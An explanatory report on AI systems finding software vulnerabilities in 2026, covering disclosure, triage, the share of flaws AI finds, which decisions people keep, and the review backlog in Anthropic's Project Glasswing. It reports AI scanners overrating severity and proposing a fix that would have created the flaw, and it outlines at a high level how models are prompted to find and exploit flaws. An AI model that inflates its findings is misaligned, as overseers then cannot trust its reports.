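# Keeping human judgement in vulnerability work when AI finds most software flaws

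## How software flaws are found and fixed, and how much of the finding AI now does

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software's security rules forbid, such as read another user's files or log in without the right password. Other flaws are only bugs. Large programs contain many of both, and an industry exists to find the vulnerabilities before criminals and spies do and to get fixes onto people's machines. Until recently, people did most of the finding, using software tools. In 2026, AI systems took over a good part of it, and the number of published vulnerabilities rose steeply. About 95,000 had entered the public catalogue by early November, according to Chris Goettl of the software firm Ivanti in Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). In mid-year, forecasters still expected about 66,000 for the whole year, according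 to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026).

### One flaw, from discovery to installed update

Administrators use the program OpenSSH to log in to remote computers. In autumn 2026 a researcher, Özgün Kültekin of Wakefield, reported that on some Linux systems OpenSSH accepted passwords for accounts that should not accept any. The technology site Hackaday (2026) covered what happened next, and the case shows most of the stages a vulnerability goes through.

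The usual practice after finding a flaw is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maintainers privately and publishes the details only after a fix or an agreed period. Maintainers look after a project and decide what goes into it. In open source, where anyone may read and reuse the code, they are often unpaid. A good report includes a proof of concept, which demonstrates that the flaw can be triggered. Keeping the flaw secret gives maintainers time to fix it, though less than it used to. The OpenSSH team wrote in its release notes that, in a number of cases, a different researcher had independently found a security bug after AI tools had identified it. The team now releases fixes more often instead of saving them up.

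The maintainers then do triage, which means working out whether the flaw is real, whether it is a vulnerability or just a bug, how serious it is and what to do about it. For Google's Chrome browser, this used to take a person 5 to 30 minutes or more per report, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability depends on the project's threat model, its statement of which attackers and actions it defends against, and competent people can disagree about it. Hackaday also describes an Android flaw that the security firm Bitdefender reported to Google. An app with no permissions and no code could crash a phone repeatedly, in most cases until the owner wiped it. Nobody disputed that the flaw was real, but Google closed the report as not a security issue. Hackaday's writer thought it sounded very much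 like one.

Next, somebody writes the fix. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that the common mistake is to block only the attack in the report without fixing its root cause, so a slightly different attack still works. OpenSSH's maintainers published their release and credited Kültekin in the notes.

The flaw also needs a name that everyone can use. The CVE Program runs the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities and authorises several hundred software makers, platforms and security firms to issue entries, called CVE records. Kültekin's flaw became CVE-2026-123158 some days after the press first covered it. A record does little more than identify a flaw. Ray Carney of the security firm Tenable said at a forum in July that an organisation cannot tell from a record's existence whether to deal with that flaw first (forum notes, CVE Program, 2026). Severity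 ratings (low, medium, high or critical) are meant to help with that, but their coverage has become less complete. The US standards institute NIST used to add its own rating to most records but narrowed that work in April 2026, according to Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm*. Sonatype sells a substitute, so it has an interest in making the gap look large.

A fix protects users only once they install the update. Companies often test updates first, in case a fix breaks other software, and home users put off restarting. Meanwhile, attackers can study the published fix and work backwards to the flaw. They were quick to target the OpenSSH flaw. The monitoring firm GreyNoise saw intrusions on its decoy machines in Southeast Asia, and another firm recorded attempts from nine countries. On 9 November the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of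 vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal agencies three days to install the fix.

### How people searched, and how an AI finder searches

People have long found vulnerabilities by reading code and asking what its author forgot. Two kinds of tool help them. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watches for crashes. Static analysis scans the code without running it and flags patterns that often go wrong. Both are necessarily approximate, as CSET cites mathematical results showing that no algorithm can decide every interesting question about the behaviour of every program. Both also need an expert to set them up and interpret the results. Companies also offer bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. Wordfence, which protects websites built on the WordPress publishing software, reports in *The Increasing Role of AI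 in Vulnerability Research* (2026) that it pays researchers a mid-six-figure sum each year.

An AI finder is an AI system that searches code for vulnerabilities and reports them with little human guidance. Broadly like a human researcher, it reads the code, forms a hypothesis about where a security rule might fail, tries to reproduce the failure, and writes up the result. Microsoft's system, MDASH, splits this work among more than 100 AI agents, which are copies of language models with separate jobs. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft pits more than 100 AI agents against each other* (2026), the system maps the parts of a program that an attacker could reach, and one group of agents flags suspicious places. Another group argues for and against each suspicion. The system then merges duplicates, and a last group tries to trigger the flaw. AI finders also run older tools. For example, an agent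 can set up a fuzzer, read its results and adjust the next run. Google repeats its scans of Chrome because the same model can give different answers on different runs.

Language models suit this work partly because most vulnerabilities are variations on old ones, as CSET notes, and the models are good at recognising familiar patterns in unfamiliar code. They also find flaws that people and older tools had missed. *Project Glasswing* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security. The model also found a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers patched both flaws, which is decent outside evidence that they were real. Anthropic also says that the model found nearly all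 of its vulnerabilities without any human steering, but there is only the company's word for this.

An AI finder first produces candidate findings, which are suspected vulnerabilities that nobody has checked yet, and only some of these lead to reports and then fixes. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) covers the later stages for MDASH, Microsoft's AI vulnerability scanner, on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. Microsoft's researchers sent 59 reports. By the time of writing, the kernel's maintainers had accepted 38 fixes, and 33 flaws had CVE records. Some of the rest may simply have been waiting. The number of candidates dropped before reporting is usually not made public. When Microsoft announced MDASH's first 16 Windows vulnerabilities in the spring, it did not disclose how many candidates it had started from, as iTnews pointed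 out in *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs*. Microsoft did report that MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in a private piece of code, with no false alarms. That is a good score, but it comes from one small program, and the false alarm rate on Windows itself remains unknown.

### Is AI now the main discoverer?

The claim that AI finds most software flaws could mean that AI produces most reports, finds most confirmed vulnerabilities, or finds most of the vulnerabilities that attackers later exploit. The evidence is different for each.

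The claim that AI finds most software flaws is best supported by data on submitted reports. Wordfence began asking researchers in late November 2025 whether they had used AI. They said they had for 16% of submissions in the first full week of data, and for about 66% by April 2026. Wordfence pays the same either way, so researchers have no financial reason to lie. But the question was whether they had used AI "in some form", which covers everything from a system that did the whole search to a chatbot that explained one function. The figures also come from only one bounty programme, which covers one family of software.

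Wordfence says that its volume of submissions has risen by 453% since October 2025. If total volume grew about five and a half times while the share without declared AI use fell from 84% to 34%, the number of those reports roughly doubled. This estimate is rough because the two baselines are some weeks apart, and it fails if submissions had already more than doubled by late November. Still, it is more likely that AI-assisted reports added to the others than that they replaced them.

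Other sources count reports but don't show what share came from AI. On GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, private vulnerability reports rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May, according to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026). GitHub also issues CVE records, and it granted 91–94% of requests for them throughout the surge. This suggests that the extra reports that led to CVE requests were not mostly worthless, but the rate excludes reports that maintainers rejected earlier. A GitHub manager says in Garrity (2026), *The First CVE Wave*, that no single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume, so one company's scanner cannot explain the increase.

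Microsoft's monthly updates show a sharp rise in confirmed vulnerabilities. The November 2026 update fixed 1,093, against an average of around 100 a month in 2025. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *同比增 1860.32%：微软 11 月共修复 1235 个漏洞，刷新历年同月修复数纪录* (2026), relays a November tally of 1,235, which includes 142 flaws in the Edge browser. Its month-by-month table shows that Microsoft fixed fewer flaws in January and February 2026 than in the same months of 2025. The count then reached 206 in June, jumped to 622 in July and peaked at 1,411 in October. Two Chrome releases that summer contained 1,072 security fixes, more than the previous 23 stable releases combined.

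Microsoft credits AI for the volume, and Google describes AI at work throughout Chrome's process. Neither company's figure is broken down by who or what found each flaw, and a rise in fixes doesn't show that AI found them. AI also sorts reports and drafts patches at both companies, so some of the increase could be flaws that people had already found but nobody had had time to fix. More organisations now issue CVE records than before, so some old kinds of flaw are being catalogued for the first time. The catalogue's growth was also accelerating before AI tools could have caused it. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* dates one acceleration to October 2022. Still, the size and timing of the recent jump suggest that AI is finding many of the flaws. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute, counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVE records from notable organisations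 in June, more than three times the highest monthly count before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. It is hard to see what else could have multiplied Microsoft's output tenfold in half a year. AI is therefore probably the main finder of flaws at Microsoft and in Chrome, but this is an inference from timing, and nobody outside those companies can calculate AI's share.

Direct attribution gives far smaller numbers. Patrick Garrity of the security-data firm VulnCheck has been tracing every CVE record he can tie to Anthropic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports his total as 442 of the 93,450 records published in 2026 by early November, or about 0.5%. This covers only one company's credited findings, so it can't be used to estimate AI's share. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) merges his list with one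 from a Berkeley research group and counts 1,061 vulnerabilities with a known AI contribution. His other figures imply roughly 35,000 CVE records for the first half of 2026, which would make the known AI share about 3% if all 1,061 date from that period.

These counts are minimums, and probably well below the true figures. A credit line usually names a person, who need not mention using AI. Naveen Sunkavally, who is credited with finding a serious flaw in the messaging software ActiveMQ, described the discovery as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". Anyone counting by name alone would have recorded it as human work. Flaws that a company's scanner finds in the company's own code may carry no outside credit. Garrity found his 442 by searching advisories and code changes by hand, and his total is twice the number that Anthropic's own public ledger lists as fixed. The gap between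 3% on the credit lines and 66% on Wordfence's form suggests that the count depends heavily on whether anyone asks about AI use.

Attackers use very few flaws, but those are the ones that matter most to the people who run the software. CISA added 217 vulnerabilities to its list of exploited flaws in 2026 up to early November, while the full vulnerability catalogue grew by some 95,000. VulnCheck's broader list of exploited flaws gained 495 in the first half of the year. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities with a known AI contribution, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. They had used two of the 442 credited to Anthropic. Even if all 14 are among VulnCheck's 495, AI's documented share of those exploited flaws is under 3%.

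The same undercount applies here. The Windows flaw that attackers were already using when Microsoft fixed it in October was credited to three named people, with a mention of Claude, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws* (2026). The median time from publication to known exploitation was also 80 days in the first half of 2026, so it is too early to tell whether many of the summer's and autumn's flaws will be exploited. Attackers were using nearly a quarter of the exploited flaws in Garrity's data on or before the day the CVE record appeared. In those cases an attacker may well have found the flaw first, and public records cannot show whether AI helped.

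Exploitation has so far grown more slowly than discovery. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, new CVE records rose 45%, while newly exploited flaws rose 10%. On this evidence, AI has greatly increased the number of known flaws without much changing the small number that attackers exploit. That could change as better models spread.

### Two separate worries

One worry is deskilling, in which people lose an ability, or never acquire it, because a machine does the work. If a scanner can search for flaws faster and more cheaply than a person, employers may stop paying people to search, and newcomers may never learn how. This has not happened yet at Wordfence. Its founder, Mark Maunder, does not expect AI to replace human researchers in the near term, and he expects to keep working with them as they increasingly use AI. The firm runs a bounty programme and so has an interest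 in keeping researchers, but its submission figures also support his view.

The other worry is that people come to depend on findings they cannot judge. This concerns triage more than discovery, and AI is already changing triage. Wordfence's analysts now use a set of AI agents to get through their incoming reports. Google has been moving Chrome's triage towards a mix of fixed rules and AI. GitHub gives its reviewers AI help with research, although it says that they still make every decision. A person who signs off an AI's finding after another AI has checked it may be exercising judgement or may only be agreeing, and nobody can tell which from the signature. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking automation bias.

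A team can have either problem without the other. Its members might stop searching for flaws by hand but still judge every report well, or they might search by hand every week but accept the scanner's reports without reading them.

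## Deciding which judgements people must keep

Thomas Ptacek's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (30 March 2026) makes a serious argument for no longer paying people to search for vulnerabilities. Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting flaws for a living, predicts that a substantial amount of high-impact research, maybe most of it, will soon consist of pointing an AI agent at a program's source code and typing "find me zero days", meaning flaws the maintainers don't know about.

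### The argument that human finding is ending

Ptacek starts with what a language model has learned in training, before it sees the code in question: how the parts of well-known programs connect, every documented type of flaw, and the published methods for turning a flaw into an attack. People needed years to learn this. Specialists who attacked browsers, for example, had to study how font-handling code arranges its data in memory, a dull subject that mattered only because attackers could supply the fonts.

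Ptacek argues that the search itself also suits a machine. A researcher looks for known types of mistake and then works out whether an attacker's input can reach them. Attempts to exploit a flaw either work or fail, so an agent gets clear feedback, and it never gets bored. His main evidence is a method that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described to him. For each file in a project, Carlini's short script prompts the model to find an exploitable vulnerability, starting from that file. Changing the starting file leads each run along a different path through the program. A second round of runs tries to confirm that an attacker could really exploit each reported flaw. Ptacek puts the success rate at almost 100%, but he doesn't say how many reports this covers or who confirmed them.

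Ptacek's last premise is that few people could do this work, and they spent their time on browsers and phones, where a working attack is worth the most. A hospital's printers and a regional bank's database were safer than the quality of their code would suggest, because no expert bothered with them. Agents make expert attention abundant, so attackers can aim at everything. Ptacek concludes that agents will replace most human vulnerability research. One researcher he respects objected that experts have never written down many of their techniques, so models may not learn them. Ptacek grants that this leaves room for the very best researchers, but he says that most of the work needs no new science and that his own most important finds tended to be the boring ones.

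### What the critics dispute

In jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition*, Brian Martin accepts the direction of the forecast but questions its speed. He says good results take a lot of preparation. When he gave ChatGPT a simple version of Carlini's task a couple of years earlier, it made up every vulnerability it reported and some of the files. That test is too old to be strong evidence against the models of 2026.

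Martin is more persuasive on defences. A friend of Ptacek's expected layers of protection to keep attacks difficult even when flaws are easy to find. Martin replies that those layers don't protect a public website that runs a visitor's text as a database command, and that most attackers don't need the rarest flaws. Both points support Ptacek's argument more than they weaken it, because if ordinary flaws do most of the damage, being better than AI at finding rare ones won't keep many people employed.

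Other practitioners say that finding flaws was never the goal. The newsletter The Reformed Analyst argues that security teams already had more findings than they could use, and that AI moves human effort "from detection to decision". Teams that used to spend their time throwing out false alarms now have to rank real flaws, and they still have a backlog. This is a good argument for keeping people, but it gives little reason to keep those who search for flaws.

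In *Vulnerability Research in the Age of AI* (2026), a researcher at Snyk, which sells code-scanning tools, goes through the job stage by stage. The researcher thinks choosing what to investigate is the stage least likely to be taken over by AI. Models already help with reading earlier work. When they search code directly, they do well on flaws within a small area of code but often miss those that depend on business rules spread across a program. The researcher expects this weakness to fade within a few years. Models are also very good at building search tools. One set up a working fuzzer in about the time it took to make a coffee, instead of a day or two.

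A Snyk researcher calls proofs of concept "essentially solved". In one trial, a model took about two minutes of prompting and a few hours of running to turn a published memory flaw into a working attack, which would have taken the researcher about a week. Reporting is different because the recipient didn't choose to use AI and may have little time, so the sender has to verify every statement. Given that checking, the researcher often finds it faster to write the report by hand.

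Over a longer period, the trend could reverse. Root Evidence's *AI and the Artisan Vulnerability Researcher* predicts that AI will use up the easy flaws, perhaps over a decade or more, leaving flaws that only skilled people can find. This prediction depends on AI failing to find those, which the author calls a bet. It also depends on the supply of easy flaws running down, but Martin counted 265 vulnerabilities disclosed in 69 days in a single AI package, OpenClaw.

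### How the premises have held up

Evidence from Firefox supports the premise about knowledge. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of the browser after testing Claude Mythos Preview. In a post that LWN's *Firefox* reproduces in part, Mozilla wrote that it had found no category of flaw that people can find and the model can't. It also hadn't seen any flaw that an elite researcher could not have found, according to SC Media's *Firefox report offers early insight into Claude Mythos AI model*. The model therefore matched experts on one large program. That doesn't settle whether it can match them on undocumented techniques, or on business software whose rules exist mainly in people's heads. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right,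 the ability is more widespread than Anthropic's publicity suggests, which strengthens Ptacek's case.

The premise about clear feedback holds for only part of the work. Discussing an early AI finder in CyberScoop's 2025 article *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, Casey Ellis, founder of the bounty platform Bugcrowd, said that AI hacking tools do best on flaws that a program can easily confirm. Results from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, show the limit. In November 2026 an Anthropic scanner sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* on daniel.haxx.se that the maintainers accepted five and judged another 36 to be real bugs but not vulnerabilities. The scanner therefore found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases but classified only five of them correctly. Curl had recently raised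 its bar for the lowest severity, which accounts for some of the difference.

AI has clearly reduced the expert attention needed to search for flaws. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported flaws to 680 open-source projects, few of which can ever have had an elite researcher's attention. The attacks that Ptacek expected had not followed by mid-year, when exploitation was still growing much more slowly than discovery. Expert attention remains scarce at the next stage, human triage, which Anthropic calls its rate-limiting step. Filippo Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the Go programming language's security team, reaches the same conclusion as a recipient of reports. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, he says the difficulty now is working out which potential issues are real.

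Ptacek was therefore largely right about the search for known types of flaw, but people still have to decide what the findings mean.

### Which people, and for what

People check the AI's findings, and most of that work requires the ability to assess a flaw rather than find one. The maintainer of Little CMS, a colour-management library, writes in *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026) that he put the comment "This can potentially be an overflow" above some safe code. Within days he received reports of a "high importance vulnerability" there. He could dismiss them because he knew that another part of the program had already checked the data. But checking also includes asking what the AI missed. Its reports won't show that, so someone who can find flaws has to search independently.

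People are also a fallback. An AI system can go offline, become too expensive or miss some type of flaw. A second system may cover an outage, but it could well miss the same type of flaw. This is the strongest reason to keep some people who can find flaws unaided. The Snyk researcher wants research teams to look for entirely new classes of vulnerability, which would also keep such people in practice.

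Accountability requires less skill in finding flaws. CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source projects such as Kubernetes, asks anyone who reports an AI finding to take personal responsibility for its quality, and holds developers accountable for AI-written fixes they submit. A person can answer for a finding she could never have made herself, but her signature is worth little, whatever its legal effect, unless she understands the evidence and has the power to refuse.

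The people who know the context are usually maintainers and product owners, many of whom have never hunted for a vulnerability. Michiel Prins of HackerOne, another bounty platform, gave CyberScoop the example of a loophole in a company's workflow. Spotting it requires knowing what the application is for and how the business works. An assessor with that knowledge can judge such a flaw, but finding it also takes skill at hunting vulnerabilities.

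Most of the people an organisation keeps can therefore be assessors, with a smaller group of finders for missed flaws and for failures. But the two skills overlap. Snyk's researcher warns that people who let a model read the code for them are less likely to get to know it well, and assessors rely on that knowledge too.

### Seven decisions

A machine can take over a decision more safely if another machine can check the answer and people can reverse a mistake. Somebody has to be accountable for the decision whether a person or a machine makes it.

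| Decision | Can a machine check the answer? | Can people undo an error? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to search | Partly. It can map the code that attackers can reach, but it cannot say which harm matters most. | Usually, by searching again. Nobody can undo an unauthorised scan. | Whoever commissions the search |
| Whether the flaw is real | Largely, if a proof of concept runs against the actual software. A failed attempt proves little. | Yes, if the team keeps rejected reports and no attacker gets there first. | The sender, then the maintainer |
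| Whether it breaks the threat model | Only against the written text, which may itself be wrong. | Yes for one report. A bad rule repeats the error on every similar one. | The maintainers |
| Severity | Partly. A formula is consistent, but its inputs require judgement. | Yes, though the fix may then come late. | The maintainers, and each user organisation for its own systems |
| Whom to tell and when | No, apart from dates and whether the flaw is already public. | No. | The finder's organisation, with the maintainers |
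| Which fix to accept | Partly. Tests can show that a known attack fails and that old functions still work. | Partly. A new release helps only those who install it. | The maintainer who accepts the code |
| When to stop searching | No. It can count findings and costs, but not the flaws that remain. | Yes, by resuming, unless attackers use the gap. | Whoever pays, with the maintainers |

Even the decision that is easiest to check can go wrong. CNCF has seen proofs of concept that copy code out of a project and attack the copy. The demonstration works, but it doesn't show that the real program is vulnerable, and often the real program is safe. Somebody has to confirm that the attack goes through the interfaces an outsider would use.

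Rating a flaw's severity takes judgement, even though a standard formula called CVSS can produce a score from a set of questions about the flaw. curl has stopped using CVSS, and its security team instead pools what it knows and chooses a rough level. Among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Anthropic's policy is to defer to the maintainers in most such disagreements.

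Disclosure has the least room for error, and the rules for it are changing. From January 2027, Anthropic aims to replace its earlier 90-day deadline by sharing details of high and critical flaws after 30 days and of others after 45, or sooner if a fix comes out. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 14 more days to maintainers who are making progress, so someone has to judge who qualifies. Valsorda thinks secrecy matters much less now, because attackers can ask their own models. Curl already handles reports of low and medium severity in public. That may be sensible for minor flaws, but it makes a wrong severity rating much harder to undo.

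Someone who understands the code needs to review proposed fixes. One of the 45 findings sent to curl had the problem backwards, and its recommended change would have created the vulnerability it described.

Deciding when to stop is mostly a judgement about value. Pen Test Partners' *AI noise and the effect it’s having on vulnerability disclosure programs* argues that reporting a thousand instances of one underlying mistake doesn't materially improve security. The developers need one example and then a check of every similar place. CNCF suggests retiring or rewriting a component that keeps producing similar bugs. After accepting five findings, all of low severity, curl may reconsider taking part in the scanning programme.

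### Approving, sampling and auditing

A team can have people approve every item before anything happens, check a sample of decisions, or write the rules the system follows and audit the results.

Approval is the only one of these that reliably gives a person the chance to stop each error before it does harm, but it is slow. By 2 November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidate findings, or about 17%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, 3,225 of them without this outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic says in its policy that its reports "generally" reflect findings that a human researcher has confirmed. Unless the company's own staff check those 3,225 findings, this is true of only a minority of its reports.

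Companies also leave this kind of work out when they describe their systems. In 2025 an AI system from the start-up XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* calls the system "fully autonomous" and says it "requires no human input", but also says that the company's security team reviewed findings before submission to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. People also chose the targets and helped to extract each bounty programme's rules. They made mistakes, and one programme that didn't allow automatic scanners removed XBOW. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches (2025) argues that anyone who can veto the output is part of the system, and he puts such tools at level 3 or 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. He works on a competing system, but XBOW's own account supports his view.

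It is harder to say what XBOW's reviewers contributed, because automated checks had already tested the findings, for example by opening a web page to see whether an injected script ran. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who worked on the system, credits its success to these fixed checks and warns against trusting a language model to confirm a vulnerability. XBOW also writes that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real issue, but its own figures contradict this. Of nearly 1,060 submissions, programmes had resolved 130 and acknowledged 303. Another 208 were duplicates, 209 were only "informative", 36 were not applicable, and many of the rest were still pending. Reviewers could hardly have caught the duplicates, since other people's reports were private. But many of the informative submissions went to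 programmes whose policies excluded that kind of flaw, and reviewers could have caught these by reading the policies. XBOW doesn't say how many findings its reviewers held back, so outsiders can't tell whether they exercised judgement or simply approved what they were given.

Sampling takes less work than checking every decision and gives an estimate of the error rate, but it can miss rare errors. If one in a hundred dismissals is wrong, a random sample of 100 dismissals will contain no errors about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). The team would have to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it. The sample also has to include rejected reports, because checking only accepted ones can't reveal which reports the system wrongly dismissed.

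With rules and audits, people decide a question once and the system applies the answer many times. One bad rule can therefore produce the same mistake hundreds of times before anyone checks. CNCF recommends that projects publish their threat model and use a language model to identify which part of it, if any, a reported flaw compromises. Maintainers should then regularly review their fixes to check whether they gave minor flaws too much priority. Curl adds outside auditors. In daniel.haxx.se's *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg invites anyone to comment on the project's public verdicts.

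These methods suit different rows of the table. People should approve every disclosure, fix and change to the threat model, because mistakes in these spread or can't be undone. They should also approve each dismissal of a potentially severe flaw while there are few enough to review individually. A team can check a sample of low severity ratings and, if it has working proofs of concept, of verdicts on whether flaws are real. It can set rules for where to search and when to stop, then audit them.

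### One report, from search to stopping rule

As an example of a finding that isn't a vulnerability, CNCF describes software that already requires root, the administrator account with full access, and lets its user take privileged actions. Suppose an AI finder examines a backup program that only administrators can run, reports that the restore command can overwrite any file on the machine, and rates this critical.

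File restoration was a reasonable place to search, since it is a risky operation. The flaw is also real in the narrow sense that the proof of concept runs and overwrites a system file, which a machine can confirm without help.

Under the written threat model, the attacker gains nothing, because an administrator can already overwrite any file. A system that compares the report with that model would therefore close the report. A good reviewer would first ask whether someone without administrator rights could cause the same result, perhaps by tampering with a backup file that the administrator later restores. This possibility isn't in the report, so the reviewer has to look for an attack, which takes the same skill as finding flaws. Wrongly dismissing the report would leave a serious flaw in place.

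If no such route exists, the severity drops from critical to none, but if one does, it could well be high. The answer also determines whom to tell. CNCF asks finders not to file a report that the threat model rules out, and to start a discussion about the threat model if they think it is wrong. That discussion can be public if the finding is harmless, but if the tampered backup works, it would reveal the attack to everyone. A person should therefore determine whether the route exists before anyone posts.

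The AI's proposed fix might stop the restore command from overwriting system files. That would block the proof of concept and pass a simple test, but would also leave administrators unable to restore a damaged machine. The maintainer should reject that fix. If the tampered backup is a real danger, the fix should verify backup files before restoring them.

Anthropic's dashboard could still count this report as a true positive even if the maintainers close it, because its true-positive rate includes real bugs outside a project's threat model. The maintainers can prevent repeats by adding a line to the threat model that excludes actions an administrator could already take. Finders that read it can stop reporting such cases and focus on input from less trusted people. Someone has to revisit that line if a later version lets ordinary users restore their own files, because otherwise the system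 would keep discarding reports that had become valid.

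## Checking whether the AI's findings are real and serious

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is probably the best-documented attempt to check AI findings in bulk. It began in April 2026 to get flaws fixed before attackers have models as capable as Mythos Preview. About 50 partner organisations ran the model on their own software, and Anthropic scanned open-source projects itself. Anthropic has published only totals and examples from the partners' findings, but it keeps a public dashboard for the open-source scans with a count at each stage.

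### From candidate to patch

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produces. Claude gives each candidate a first severity rating. Anthropic then sends some candidates to one of six outside security firms, prioritizing those that look high or critical in severity. A reviewer reproduces the issue by triggering the flaw again instead of trusting Claude's description, then decides whether it is a real bug and rates its severity again. If the finding passes, the next steps are to look for an existing fix and write a detailed report for the maintainers, who reach their own verdict and may publish a third severity rating.

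On the direct route, Anthropic sends findings to maintainers without this outside check. In May, Anthropic said it sometimes did this at maintainers' request. By November, its dashboard listed such requests as only one of the cases in which it did so.

The table shows how far the findings had progressed on two dates. The May counts come from Anthropic and from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The November counts come from the dashboard, which Anthropic had not updated by 21 November.

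| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Maintainers replied | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic calls a finding "disclosed" once it has told the maintainers, even if the flaw is not public. On both dates, most disclosed findings had not gone through the outside check (71% in May, 63% in November). Maintainers had replied to 91% of reports in May but only 71% in November. Some of the later reports may have been too recent for a reply, but several maintainers had told Anthropic in the spring that they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down.

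### A queue of three years, and a second one behind it

Between those two dates, Claude produced about 91 new candidates a day and the outside firms reviewed about 27, so the number of unreviewed candidates grew by about 64 a day, to 31,590. At 27 a day, the firms would need more than three years to review them, even if Claude stopped searching. To keep the queue from growing, they would have to work more than three times as fast.

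Reviews have recently fallen further behind than the averages suggest. On 8 October, Anthropic reported totals of more than 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 manual reviews, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Over roughly the next month, then, Claude added up to 9,000 candidates while the firms completed only a few hundred reviews.

The 3,225 candidates that went directly to maintainers don't need an outside reviewer, and leaving them out shortens the wait to a little under three years. Some candidates will also be duplicates, and software could probably remove many of those. The count of unreviewed candidates is therefore a fair measure of how far human checking has fallen behind, but a poor estimate of how many unknown vulnerabilities exist.

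Hiring more reviewers wouldn't solve the problem, because a second queue has formed behind the first. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after review. That leaves 4,147 confirmed findings unreported, up from 1,259 in May, and the maintainers may not know about them. Some will never need a report because somebody else has already sent one, but Anthropic says that many are waiting because of a lack of capacity. From May to November, the firms confirmed about 26 findings a day, but fewer than nine reviewed reports a day went out. In May, the backlog included 827 confirmed flaws with an estimated severity of high or critical.

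### What a true positive rate of 94.2% means

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the reviewed findings as real. Those findings were a sixth of the candidates, and nobody has published a rate for the rest. Echo, a software supply chain company, warns in an analysis reported by Help Net Security that the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random selection. If Anthropic sent the most promising candidates first, the rate mainly describes those.

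Anthropic could check whether the queue is as reliable as the reviewed part by having the firms review 200 candidates drawn at random from it. This would take about a week at their recent pace. If about 90% of the sample proved real, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. If only half did, the margin would be about seven points, still small enough to show that the queue was much worse than the reviewed part.

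Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive even if somebody had already reported the bug, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because it lies outside the threat model or in code that isn't normally reachable. It does this because the firms give their verdicts before the maintainers do. The true-positive rate is therefore a reasonable measure of whether Claude invents bugs, but a poor guide to how many vulnerabilities a project will have to fix. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure of impact, and accepts that the firms will sometimes have judged wrongly.

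The rise from 90.8% to 94.2% is also hard to interpret. The firms confirmed 95.7% of the findings reviewed after 22 May. Better models, a better choice of candidates for review, or reviewers who had become more willing to agree could each explain that result. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Why severity ratings fall

By late May, the outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical, so about 28% were real but less serious than the model had rated them. A security team that treated 90.6% as the share of findings that were serious would expect about 45% more serious flaws than the reviewers found.

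Anthropic used the 62.4% to estimate that its 6,202 candidates rated high or critical would yield nearly 3,900 flaws of that severity. The estimate assumes that the unreviewed candidates are as likely to be real and that severe as the reviewed ones, an assumption Echo questions.

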